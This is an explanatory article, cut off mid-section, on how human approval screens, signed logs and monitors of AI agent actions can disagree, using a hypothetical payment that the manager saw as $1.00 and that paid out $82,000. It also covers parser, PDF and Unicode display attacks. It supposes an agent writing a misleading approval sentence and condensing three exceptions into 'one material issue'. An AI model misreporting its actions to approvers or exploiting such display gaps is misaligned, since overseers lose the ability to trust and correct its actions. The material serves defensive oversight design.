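# Gaps between what people review and what is verified in signed and logged AI outputs

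## What an AI system does, what is recorded and what people see

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's payment system. Each action produces several records, including a log entry (which may be cryptographically signed), a message shown to the person who has to approve the action, and a closing summary by the agent. The people who oversee agents rarely watch the action itself and mostly rely on one of these records. Each record can pass its own check while conflicting with another, and the conflict can go unnoticed because the checks cover different things.

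Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, and Article 14 covers human oversight of those systems. These duties start in December 2027 for some uses and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 does not specify which records would show whether a given claim is true, such as a firm's statement that a person approves every external email.

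### One payment in eight forms

In a hypothetical case, a company's accounts department uses an agent to prepare payments, and a finance manager must approve each one. The agent prepares a payment for invoice 1047 from a supplier, Norwood Tools. The manager's screen reads "Pay Norwood Tools $1.00". The manager clicks "Approve", and $82,000 leaves the company's bank account. The company may well have owed Norwood $82,000, but the manager agreed to pay only $1.00.

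The harness is the software that runs the agent, and it sits between the model and the bank. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened. The program that carries out an action is therefore usually also the one that records it.

| Form | Who produces it | Who reads it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The language model | The harness | Some text and a request to pay $82,000 |
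| Tool call | The harness, from the model's request | The payment software | Payee, invoice number, amount: 82,000 |
| Execution | The payment software and the bank | Anyone who checks the bank account | $82,000 moves |
| Log entry | The harness | Engineers, auditors, automated checks | $82,000 paid; manager approved |
| Signature | The holder of the signing key, here the harness | Anyone with the matching public key | Valid |
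| Approval prompt | The interface, sometimes in the agent's words | The finance manager | $1.00 |
| Monitor verdict | An automated checker | Compliance staff | No problem found |
| Final report | The language model | Whoever set the task | "I paid invoice 1047 as approved." |

A language model produces output but does not run the operations it requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a Claude model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request names a tool and gives its arguments, the values that determine what the tool will do. Here they are the payee, the invoice number and the amount. The harness extracts these from the model's output, passes them to the payment software and returns the result to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's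 servers run the code, and the customer's program receives an account of a call it did not handle.

Only the execution moves money. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of an agent that may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For invoice 1047, the outcome is the change in the bank balance.

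The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a 2023 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a log as "a record of events" within an organization's computing assets. For an agent, those events are mostly messages, tool calls and tool results. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the Claude Code program that runs the agent also records each model request and tool execution, and logs prompts and tool results.

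Settings determine how much detail about the payment is logged. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, recommends that an entry name the model that responded, but makes the message history, which contains tool-call arguments, opt-in. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, which covers one of the company's agent products, explains that the product sends no events until an administrator sets a destination, and includes tool inputs only if the capture setting covers tool details. A company could therefore have an entry showing that the payment tool ran at 14:02, but not the amount. In the invoice case, the settings capture tool inputs, so the entry includes the full $82,000.

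To sign the entry, the harness first computes its hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always returns 256 bits. NIST's glossary entry *hash function* likens the value to a fingerprint that depends on the file's entire contents. Changing 82,000 to 1.00 in the entry produces a different hash. With an approved function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share a hash, so a matching hash is very good evidence of matching data.

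A digital signature uses a pair of keys to show who computed a hash, which the hash alone does not show. The signer applies a private key, which nobody else holds, to the hash, and anyone with the public key can check the result. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a properly implemented signature gives evidence of where the data came from and that nobody has altered them, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. It does not keep the data secret. The signer and checker must also agree on one exact sequence of bytes for the entry, called its canonical form, or unaltered data will fail the check. Systems often also link entries in a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it.

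The approval prompt comes earlier, between the tool call and the payment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies runtime approval as the only form of human control that pauses the agent for a person's decision. Most products it surveys ask about single commands or calls. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes one way to build the pause. The system saves the complete call, with its parameters, as a snapshot and sends a request to the named approver. If the approver agrees, the system reloads the snapshot and continues from the same point, so the parameters cannot change in the meantime. For invoice 1047, the snapshot would guarantee that the $82,000 payment call awaiting approval is the one that runs. However, the manager sees only a rendering, a human-readable version of the snapshot made by other software, and the guarantee does not cover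 it.

The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting language models to outside tools, recommends that programs show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, let a person refuse the call, and log tool use for audit. It words all three as "should" and leaves the screen design to the program's developers.

A monitor is an automated check, often another language model, that reads some part of a run and flags problems. The closest equivalent in testing is what Anthropic calls a model-based grader, which scores part of the transcript or outcome. In the invoice case, the monitor checks the log against the company's policy that every payment needs an approval. It finds a payment and an approval, so it passes the run without access to what the manager's screen showed.

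The agent then writes its final report, "I paid invoice 1047 as approved." The report gives no amount, so someone who knows only that the manager approved $1.00 will interpret it differently from someone who has the log open.

### Five questions about one record

People tend to ask whether a record is "verified" or "trustworthy" as if that were a single property. At least five questions hide in it:

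1. Is the record unchanged since the harness wrote it? (integrity)
2. Does it have an entry for every relevant event? (completeness)
3. Are the entries true?
4. Did the screen show faithfully what the record holds? (fidelity)
5. Did the person understand what the screen showed?

A signature check tests only whether a log entry has changed since it was signed. Suppose the connection to the bank times out during an $82,000 payment and the harness sends the payment again. Both payments go through, but the harness logs only the attempt that returned a confirmation, so $164,000 has left the account and the log shows $82,000. The signature still verifies because the stored entry is exactly as the harness wrote it. The other entries don't reveal the omission either, because the missing entry was never written.

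A complete log can still be wrong. If the harness logs every payment but a programmer made it copy the amount from the approval screen, the entry for invoice 1047 will read $1.00 instead of the amount paid. The harness signs that entry too, and the signature is valid. Dai and colleagues note that a seal shows that a record has not changed, not that what the harness wrote was true. They sort the ways a record can be wrong into omission, where something that happened is missing; rewriting, where an entry differs from what happened; and fabrication, where an entry describes something that never happened. Financial auditors have long drawn a similar distinction. Zhao borrows it from an international auditing standard, which separates completeness, meaning that every event has a record, from occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened. The $1.00 entry passes a narrow test of occurrence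 because a payment to Norwood did take place, though for a different amount.

In the case as first told, the problem is what the screen showed. The log is unchanged, complete and true, but still rather misleading. It holds a payment of $82,000 next to an approval under the manager's account at 14:02, so an auditor who reads the two together will conclude that the manager approved $82,000. The entry for the click records only that a click happened. Unless somebody chose to store the text on the screen at that moment, no later reader can recover it.

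Even if the repaired screen shows $82,000.00 in large type, the manager may still not understand the request. It may be the fortieth of the morning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, warns that people who get too many requests begin to approve them without reading. Or the manager may read every digit but not know that a colleague paid the same invoice yesterday. The amount is only one detail of what is about to happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs to know exactly what is about to happen, what the user originally allowed, and how earlier steps connect the two. It argues that conventional prompts cover only the first of these, and incompletely.

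A log entry cannot show what a person understood. According to Zhao, this is true both of a confirmation in the agent's own interface and of a grant, the more formal permission that a separate authorization server issues. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on a machine's output, but a log of confirmations is not evidence of either.

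The questions are also independent in the other direction. A manager who had just telephoned Norwood about the $82,000 might understand the payment even with a faulty screen and no log.

### Four causes of a mismatch

The same "$1.00" could have reached the manager's screen in several ways, and what would prevent it differs from one to the next.

An attacker might have created the gap between what a person sees and what the system does. Suppose the screen prints the payee's name and then the amount, and a supplier has registered its name as "Norwood Tools $1.00" followed by a long run of blank space. The blank space pushes the real amount past the edge of the box, so it is on the page but out of view. An attacker can also mislead people through a tool, because whoever provides the tool also supplies descriptive text about it. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires programs to treat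 a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The mismatch can also come from a software fault, with no one intending harm. The invoice lists one machine at $82,000, but the screen shows $1 because its code reads the quantity instead of the price. Such faults occur in ordinary use. *CUAWright* (2026) describes an agent filing a travel reimbursement claim in a test application whose review page gave the dates of the expenses as 2 December to 21 November. The application had sorted the dates as text, so "02" came before "21". The stored claim was correct, and the agent noted a display defect and left the data unchanged. Logs can have faults too. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that it rejects any reply containing several calls, tells the model to send just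 one, and leaves both the rejected reply and the rejection out of its log, which still looks orderly.

A third possibility is that the model misreported the payment. Some approval screens show a sentence that the agent writes, and the agent might have written "Pay Norwood Tools $1.00 to confirm account details" while its tool call contained 82,000. It is hard to establish whether the agent made a mistake or deceived the manager, and the difference matters little to the manager when approving the payment. The remedy proposed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* works in both cases. The screen takes the tool and recipient from the monitor's record instead of the agent's paraphrase, and the call is checked again if its arguments change after the review.

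Ordinary shortening is probably the hardest cause to design away, because people need short screens. If invoice 1047 has seven lines and the first is a $1.00 registration fee, a screen that shows the first line and "6 more" is accurate but leaves out most of the invoice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a plain-language summary of the action, with the agent's reasons and earlier steps in a panel that the user can expand. Much then depends on what the designer keeps in the summary. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical case from commercial insurance. A program finds three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines in one application, and the agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends accepting the risk. A junior underwriter, who lacks the authority to approve a risk of that size, approves it from the summary. That summary is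 arguably wrong as well as short, because it turns three exceptions into one, and the line between the two is not always clear. An attacker who knows where a screen cuts off its text can also exploit the cutoff.

An investigator could not tell the causes apart from the payment's log entry alone, because it shows $82,000 in all four cases. The signature would verify in every case too, because nobody changed the entry after the harness signed it. The investigator would also need to see the text as the manager saw it and to know which program or model composed it.

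## What a signature on an AI output covers

Programmers decide what a signature covers before any key is used. For invoice 1047, they left the manager's screen out of what the harness signs. The language model has no part in these decisions and holds no key. Other software, usually the harness or a gateway (a program that forwards or refuses the agent's requests), signs records of the model's output.

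### From a payment to signed bytes

Signing the payment record takes four steps, and checking it takes a fifth.

1. Choose the fields. A programmer decides which facts go into the record. Suppose they are the payee, the invoice number and the amount.
2. Put them in canonical form. For this payment, that comes to 55 bytes.
3. Hash the bytes. The harness runs all 55 through SHA-256.
4. Sign the hash. The harness applies its private key and stores the resulting signature with the record.
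5. Verify. The checker rebuilds the canonical bytes from the record, hashes them again and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

If the test succeeds, the checker knows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these 55 bytes.

Checking the signature still does not establish what the signed bytes mean. *PSEA Token Profile* (Yossif, 2026) proposes a format for signed proof that a person approved an action. It requires sums of money to appear either as strings or as whole numbers of the smallest unit, so that 25.00 becomes 2500. A program using whole numbers would write the $82,000 on invoice 1047 as 8200000. A program that treats amounts as dollars would read the same validly signed record as $8.2 million. A field for the currency and unit would fix this, but someone has to think to add it at step 1.

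The checker also does not know whether the record, including its times, is true. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes a format for a signed "receipt" for each action an agent takes. The format builds on an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) design for public logs of signed statements. The signer chooses the time on a receipt, and Toraman forbids checkers to infer from such times that an approval came before the action. If a record puts the approval at 14:02 and the payment at 14:03, an auditor has only the signer's claim that the approval came first.

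At step 4, Toraman has the signer put a fixed label in front of the hash, with a different label for each kind of record. Without these labels, an attacker might present a signature made for one purpose as a signature on something else.

### Canonical JSON under RFC 8785

Agents' tool calls and logs are mostly formatted as JSON, which allows the same data to be written in many ways. Fields can come in any order, spaces between them are optional, and a payment amount of 82000 can also appear as 82000.00 or 8.2e4. A person would read all of these versions as the same payment, but each has a different hash.

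One solution is to encode the data as a block of letters and digits and sign that block, as the common signing format JSON Web Signature does. The checker then works on the bytes exactly as they arrived, but nobody can read the record without decoding it first. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785) instead keeps the record as ordinary JSON and gives the signer and the checker rules for deriving the same bytes from it.

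A program first parses the text, which means working out its fields and values. It then writes everything out again without spaces between the elements, spelling each number and string in the single way that JavaScript would. It sorts the fields by name, including those of any object inside another object, but leaves lists in their original order. Finally, it encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes. The harness might start with this:

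```
{ "payee": "Norwood Tools", "invoice": 1047, "amount": 82000.00 }
```

The canonical form is:

```
{"amount":82000,"invoice":1047,"payee":"Norwood Tools"}
```

Small departures from the rules can make signature checks fail. Yossif warns that a built-in sorting option on Apple platforms ignores capital letters and so puts "endedAt" before "endReason", which is the wrong order. A record signed on such a device would fail verification on a server that sorts correctly. Yossif's own draft also departs from the rules, because it requires RFC 8785 in full but tells programmers to sort names by Unicode code point, while the RFC sorts them by UTF-16 code unit. The two orders agree for field names in plain English letters but differ for some rarer characters, including emoji.

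RFC 8785 also leaves the characters in a string as they are. The "é" in a payee's name might be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on a screen but hash differently. Toraman requires signers to use the composed form, which here is the single character, and forbids checkers from converting anything before hashing.

These failures are fairly safe because the system rejects a good record and somebody investigates. The more dangerous failure is when the check passes but two programs read different contents from the same record.

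### A repeated field and a large integer

Suppose the signed record gives the amount twice:

```
{"amount":1.00,"amount":82000,"invoice":1047,"payee":"Norwood Tools"}
```

When a field is repeated, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the approval screen keeps the first and the payment software keeps the last, the manager sees $1.00 and the software pays $82,000. A signature over the raw text is valid in both programs because both have the same bytes.

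Canonicalization alone does not remove the danger. If the signer and the checker both keep the last value, they get a record with a single amount of 82000, and the signature verifies. A screen that reads the original text and keeps the first value will still show $1.00.

RFC 8785 rules this case out by banning duplicate names and requiring a program to confirm that the data comply before acting on them. Many parsers silently drop duplicates, so a check after parsing can miss them. The RFC's sample code starts from an object that a parser has already built, and its comments warn that it omits error handling. Toraman is more specific and requires the checker to reject duplicates during parsing instead of keeping the last value.

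Large integers cause a different problem. RFC 8785 treats every number as an IEEE 754 double, the 64-bit format that JavaScript uses for ordinary numbers. A double can represent every whole number up to 2^53, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, but only some of those above it. The next whole number, ending in 993, rounds to the one ending in 992.

A database identifier can be too large for a double to represent exactly, though no invoice is that large. Suppose the payment record includes the transfer reference 9007199254740993. A program that reads it as a double will write 9007199254740992 in the canonical form. The two references then have the same canonical bytes and the same hash, so a signature made for one transfer also verifies for the other. Payment software that handles long integers exactly will act on the reference ending in 993, while a reviewer's browser may show the one ending in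 992.

The standard is less firm here than on duplicates. It requires that all numbers be expressible as doubles, and recommends writing longer integers as strings, which keep every digit. On a strict reading, this bars 9007199254740993, but the procedure has no step that stops when a number does not fit exactly. One of the RFC's examples turns 333333333.33333329 into 333333333.3333333, with a note that numbers are subject to rounding. A program that follows the steps could therefore accept the long reference. Toraman closes this gap by requiring checkers to reject fractions and any integer above 2^53 − 1 or below −(2^53 − 1).

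### Two parsers and one signed login

A serious case of parser disagreement came to light in 2025 in ruby-saml, a library that web applications use for single sign-on. When an employee logs in, the company's identity provider sends the application a signed XML document that names the user. The document passes through the employee's browser, so only the signature stops the employee from changing the name. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that the library read this document with two XML parsers, and that an attacker could write a document in which each parser found a different signature.

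In this format, the signature covers a small block of data that contains a hash of the part naming the user. A checker has to confirm that the signature matches the block and that the hash in the block matches the user's details. The library made both comparisons, but it took the signed block from one parser's reading and the hash from the other's, so both could succeed even when the hash did not come from the signed block. As a result, an attacker with one valid signature from the company's identity provider, such as the one on their own login, could log in as any user.

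*CVE-2025-25292 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, classifies the flaw as both an "Interpretation Conflict" and a failure to verify a signature properly. GitHub's researchers found an exploitable case in GitLab, a widely used software development platform, and reported it to the company.

The library's maintainer released a fixed version, 1.18.0, in March 2025. The fix kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken applications built on the library. GitHub sees the missing connection between the two comparisons as the more fundamental fault. If the library had taken the hash from the block whose signature it had just checked, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers. GitHub adds that software should take information only from the exact part it verified.

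The repair took longer for users of an older branch of the library. Version 1.12.4 also included a patch, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025), an advisory from December, reports that the patch was incomplete and advises users to move to 1.18.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw in the same old versions. The canonicalization step could return an empty string when given invalid XML, and the library then hashed that string without treating it as an error.

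A company could easily build the same weakness into an agent's approval system. If the approval screen, the policy check and the payment software each parse the signed request separately, any two of them could get different results. It would be safer to parse the request once, verify it, and give all three programs the result.

### Fields outside the signature

A file can contain both signed and unsigned text, and software may treat the unsigned text as if it were signed. A signature cannot be part of the data it signs, so the element that contains it must be left out of the hash. A researcher found that in GitHub's Enterprise product, someone could insert a user's name into that unsigned element, and the software would use it to decide who had logged in, while the signature remained valid. GitHub fixed the flaw with stricter parsing to ensure that the signature covered all the data used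 for the login.

Agent receipts can also have unsigned parts. A receipt needs an identifier for the public key used to check it, and Toraman's format allows that identifier to be in a section of the outer envelope that the signature does not cover. The checker may use an unsigned identifier to find the key, but must not report it as the identity of the envelope's sender, since anyone could change it without invalidating the signature.

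Other data enter a signature only as a hash. In Yossif's format, a readable description of the action is sent unsigned with a signed token that contains the description's hash. The server that carries out the action has to hash the description again and compare the result with the hash in the token. If a reviewer's software displays the description without making that comparison, the reviewer sees unsigned text next to a valid signature. Toraman's receipts likewise contain a hash of an action's parameters, not the parameters, so an auditor with only the receipt for invoice 1047 could verify the receipt but could not read the amount.

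Hashes from different systems are also hard to compare. If the harness hashes the payee, invoice number and amount, and the bank hashes the payee, amount and date, the two hashes will differ even though both describe the same payment. An IETF draft on a "Canonical Action Identifier" tries to solve this by specifying the required fields for each type of action. It does not claim that matching identifiers show who acted, with what authority, or whether the action took place.

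### The gateway's key and the manager's key

Suppose the company adds a fourth field to the record, "approved by", with the finance manager's name. The signature covers the field, so nobody can replace the name later without detection. But the gateway wrote the name and signed the record with its own key, so the signature doesn't prove that the manager approved anything.

In *The NOA Action Digest*, a companion draft about linking an approval to later events, Toraman (2026) notes that the authorization record names the approver in a field and the gate's key signs the record, "which is not the same thing." The draft on receipts explains that, as a result, a receipt naming someone who has never held a key verifies exactly like one naming the true approver. Toraman therefore requires any checker that reports on an approval to state that the result rests on the name alone.

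The company can get stronger evidence by giving the manager a key. In Yossif's design, the private key is stored in protected hardware, for example the manager's phone, and the hardware uses it only after the owner enters a PIN or passes a similar check. The phone then signs a token that includes the hash of this payment. The standard security keys people use to log in to websites do not work for this, because they sign a fixed login structure and cannot sign arbitrary records.

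| | Gateway's key | Key on the manager's phone |
|---|---|---|
| What a valid signature establishes | The gateway's key signed this record | The phone's key signed this record, after an unlock if the hardware enforces one |
| Where the manager's name comes from | Text that the gateway wrote | The company's list of who holds which key |
| Who could produce a false approval | Anyone who controls the gateway | Anyone who can unlock the phone's key, or software that misleads the manager |
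| What remains open | Whether the manager was involved at all | Who unlocked it, and what that person saw and understood |

Proposals differ in what they claim a personal key proves. Another IETF draft describes a token in which a key on a device attests that "a specific human" authorized one action. Yossif more cautiously says that the profile does not by itself prove a particular person's identity. This seems right, because the company linked the key to the manager when it registered the phone, and a colleague who knows the PIN can produce the same signature.

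The phone's software also prepares the record, and the protected hardware only signs it. Malicious software on the phone could show the manager a payment of $1.00 and send the hardware the hash of a payment for $82,000. Security researchers call the goal of preventing this "What You See Is What You Sign", and Yossif leaves it out of scope. Toraman notes that even on an uncompromised phone, signing a request without opening it leaves the same evidence as reading and approving it.

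All of this assumes that nobody else can access the private key. Toraman acknowledges that the reference software for the action digest keeps the key that signs execution permissions inside the running program those permissions are meant to protect. An attacker who took over that program could sign permissions that look genuine.

### Content Credentials on images

Content Credentials are signed records attached to media files under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An image generator that supports the standard can attach a credential stating that a trained model made the picture, and a camera can attach one stating that it captured the picture.

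The signed record, called a manifest, contains assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions describe, for example, the device or program that produced the file and the edits that followed. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and the signature covers the claim. One assertion holds a hash of the file's content, excluding the part that stores the manifest. The signature therefore covers the picture only indirectly, so a validator has to check every hash as well as the signature. ruby-saml failed to do the equivalent.

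Recent versions of the standard distinguish three results. A manifest is well-formed if it has the right structure, valid if the signature and hashes also check out, and trusted if the signer's certificate also traces back to an authority on a list that the validator accepts. None of these means that the assertions are true. A casual reader could easily think "trusted" describes the picture rather than the signer's certificate.

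Most people see even less than this. A viewer that supports the standard typically shows a small "CR" mark, which opens a short summary of who signed the file, which tool made it and whether AI was involved. Many websites remove the manifest when someone uploads a picture, which leaves the viewer with nothing to show. A missing credential is therefore poor evidence that a picture did not come from an AI model.

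In September 2025, photographer Adam Horshack showed that his Nikon Z6III camera could sign a false credential. Nikon had added C2PA support to the camera for news organizations and others who need a high level of trust in their images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that the flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. The camera would combine a signed picture with an unsigned one and sign the result as authentic.

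Horshack then got the camera to sign a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) notes that this was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen. The picture passed validation because the hash matched and the signature came from a real Nikon camera, but the credential wrongly described the image as a photograph.

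Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4, according to an email to customers that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. The next day, it announced that it had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect cameras that already had one. Nikon then said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

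A software fix alone would not have been enough, because pictures that the flawed cameras had already signed would have continued to pass. Revoking a camera's certificate deals with those pictures, but it may also invalidate hundreds of genuine ones from the same camera, because nothing in the signatures distinguishes them from the fakes. Revocation also depends on every viewer checking whether a certificate is still valid. In late 2026, a viewer that skips this check would still accept the flying pug picture.

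A watermark might have exposed the fake. Some image generators hide a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect later. If the pug picture had carried one, and the pattern had survived conversion to Nikon's file format, the file would have had both a valid camera credential and an image generator's mark. A validator that checks only hashes and certificates would not detect the conflict, because it doesn't check for watermarks, and the watermark detector doesn't read the manifest. C2PA uses watermarks mainly to find the manifest when a copy of a picture has lost it.

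When a credential and a watermark detector conflict, neither should automatically override the other. Detectors sometimes find a pattern that is not there, and a real photograph can pick up a watermark when someone retouches it with an AI tool. A person who sees both results at least knows there is something to investigate, but software that displays only the credential hides the conflict.

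## How stored text and displayed text come apart

A signature covers bytes, but people read text on a screen, which also depends on the program that displays it, its settings, the font and the window size. The finance manager could therefore see "$1.00" for invoice 1047 even if the signed amount is $82,000, the signature is valid, the key is safe and every parser returns the same result.

### What You See Is What You Sign

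Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the cryptography company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "What You See Is What You Sign" (WYSIWYS) in 1998. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, a system with this property can demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and lets them sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the phrase is literally false, because a signer only ever sees one possible representation of the bits. They propose a more precise requirement. Let *doc* be the signed bytes, F_S the steps that turn them into the signer's view, and F_V the steps that turn them into the view of whoever checks the signature later. Then:

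F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

The symbol ≡ here means "has the same meaning as", and the relation must hold at any later time and on any computer. The two views need not look identical. For example, a faxed order is still valid if the copy is blurry but complete and unambiguous.

This requirement is too weak for approving an agent's payment. If the manager and the auditor use the same faulty screen, their views agree because both show $1.00, but the payment software sends $82,000. In an approval system, the views must also match what the payment software will do with the record.

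Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, tested whether office software of the time met even the weaker requirement. They made a Word document whose text read "I did not have" before the 16th of the month and "I did have" afterwards. The file contained both phrases and a date field that determined which one appeared, so the bytes and the signature stayed the same. They got similar results with Excel, PDF and HTML email. In one scenario, an employee's expense form shows small sums to the manager who signs it and large ones to the clerk who issues the check.

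Signing programs that did not interpret document formats accepted the altered Word, Excel and PDF files. A product built into Microsoft Office also accepted the altered Word and Excel files, because it checked the signature as the document opened, before the text changed. Another product blocked the date fields but still allowed macros, which are small programs inside a document. One of Adobe Acrobat's two signature types resisted the attacks well. Kain and colleagues report that their tests stopped their university from adopting a flawed signing system. They also note that Austrian law already limited signatures to formats without "dynamic changes" or "invisibilities".

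One remedy is to sign an image of the document. *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, by Alsaid and Mitchell, describes a product that prints a document to an image file, shows the signer that image and signs it. This works, though the files are larger and less flexible. It suits contracts better than agents' payments, because payment software needs the amount as data. The company would have to store the amount separately from the image, and the two could then differ.

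Another remedy is to restrict what a document may contain. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) present a method that works directly only for ASCII text, a set of 128 characters that covers English letters, digits and common punctuation. Anything more elaborate needs a specially defined layout language. They also consider general-purpose computers untrustworthy for signing in principle, because proving that nobody has tampered with one is extremely hard.

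A third approach is to sign the display rules along with the data. In *What You See Is What You Sign*, Scheibelhofer used signed stylesheets, the files that determine how XML data appears on a page. A checker can then apply the same rules to the same data.

### Signed PDFs with two sets of contents

This problem has lasted a long time in PDF signatures, even though the format is widely used. A program can change a PDF by adding new material at the end of the file without altering the earlier bytes. A second person can therefore sign a contract or add a comment without invalidating the first signature, which covers only the bytes that existed when it was made. PDF viewers then have to check which additions are harmless.

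In *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (2019), Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues found that 21 of 22 PDF viewers and six of eight online validation services would accept a forged or altered document as validly signed. They suggest that one reason was the lack of a standard procedure for checking PDF signatures, so developers had to devise their own. The affected companies then fixed their viewers.

The repaired viewers had a different weakness. *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) describes an attacker who prepares the document before anyone signs it. The file displays the text the signer expects but also contains hidden content. After the signing, the attacker appends a small change that the viewer treats as harmless, and the hidden content appears. This worked in 16 of 29 viewers, including Adobe Acrobat. The files complied with the PDF specification, so viewers could not simply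 reject them as malformed. *Breaking the Specification* (2021) reported that attackers could change the visible content of certified PDFs, which allow specified changes after signing, in 15 of 26 viewers.

Mainka and colleagues also released a tool that looks for hidden content before anyone signs. Checking before signing is better because a person who has already signed cannot easily prove what was on the screen.

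JSON has no macros or hidden pages, but the text inside a JSON field can still look different from what the field contains.

### Six characters that look like five letters

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the common standard, gives each character a number called a code point, written with "U+" in front. An encoding such as UTF-8 turns the code points into bytes. To display the text, an application decodes the bytes and draws the characters as shapes called glyphs, as *Data interference* (2025) explains. Two code points can have the same glyph, and some have no glyph.

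Suppose the second word of the supplier's name, "Tools", reaches the payment record like this:

| Code point | Character | Bytes in UTF-8 | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0054 | Latin capital T | 54 | T |
| U+043E | Cyrillic small o | D0 BE | o |
| U+006F | Latin small o | 6F | o |
| U+200B | Zero-width space | E2 80 8B | nothing |
| U+006C | Latin small l | 6C | l |
| U+0073 | Latin small s | 73 | s |

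The screen shows five letters, but the record stores six characters in nine bytes, compared with five bytes for the ordinary word. This spelling lengthens the canonical form of the payment record from 55 bytes to 59 and changes its hash. Both versions can have valid signatures. Neither canonicalization nor converting accented letters to their composed form makes the two versions identical.

The result is two suppliers whose names look the same. An auditor who searches the log for "Norwood Tools" will not find this payment, and a program that checks for duplicate payments by name will miss it. An attacker might do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) describes a programmer who switches keyboard layouts partway through a name and leaves one letter in the wrong alphabet. The program then fails with an error that the programmer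 cannot explain by looking at the code.

Many characters can disappear in this way. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of them. Some of the 130 may be visible in other programs, according to the paper. A hex editor, which displays a file's raw bytes, will reveal them (*Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution*, 2025), but a finance manager is unlikely to use one.

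Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because correct spelling in some languages requires them. Leroy and Davis instead recommend that editors offer to mark these characters on screen while preserving their effect on the rest of the text. They also recommend warnings for names that mix alphabets. For payments, it is probably safer to match suppliers by account number and show the manager whether the account has been paid before.

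A general filter for bad characters would not catch this example. In *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, Bray and Hoffman define a set called "Unicode Assignables" that excludes code points they consider never useful in text, including most of the old control codes. The set still allows the Cyrillic "o" and the zero-width space because both have proper uses. They call their test a low bar and refer people who design text for human readers to stricter rules.

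The font can also change the meaning. In earlier work cited by Alsaid and Mitchell, Jøsang and colleagues used font substitution to make the same document display different meanings on different computers.

### Numbers that change places

English is written from left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic from right to left. When a line mixes the two directions, software uses Unicode's bidirectional algorithm to decide the order of the characters on the screen, without changing the order in which they are stored.

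This can cause trouble without an attacker. Imagine an approval screen that prints the payee, the amount and the invoice number on one line, and a supplier with a Hebrew name. The stored text is:

```
Pay [Hebrew name] 82000 1047
```

Under the standard algorithm, the screen shows:

```
Pay 1047 82000 [Hebrew name]
```

The two numbers follow a Hebrew word, so the algorithm treats them as part of a right-to-left passage and places the second to the left of the first. A manager who reads English would take this as a payment of 1,047. Labels such as "Amount:" would help, as would displaying each field as a separate unit, which is essentially what Leroy and Davis recommend for program code.

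Unicode also has invisible characters that explicitly set text direction. Leroy and Davis show a line of code that appears to shift a number eight bits to the right but shifts it to the left, because these characters surround the operator and reverse how it is displayed. Security researchers Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson called such attacks "Trojan Source". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that the same trick could lead someone to approve an agent's command that differs from the one on the screen.

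Banning the direction characters would not fix everything. The Hebrew invoice line contains none of them.

### Control codes and false log entries

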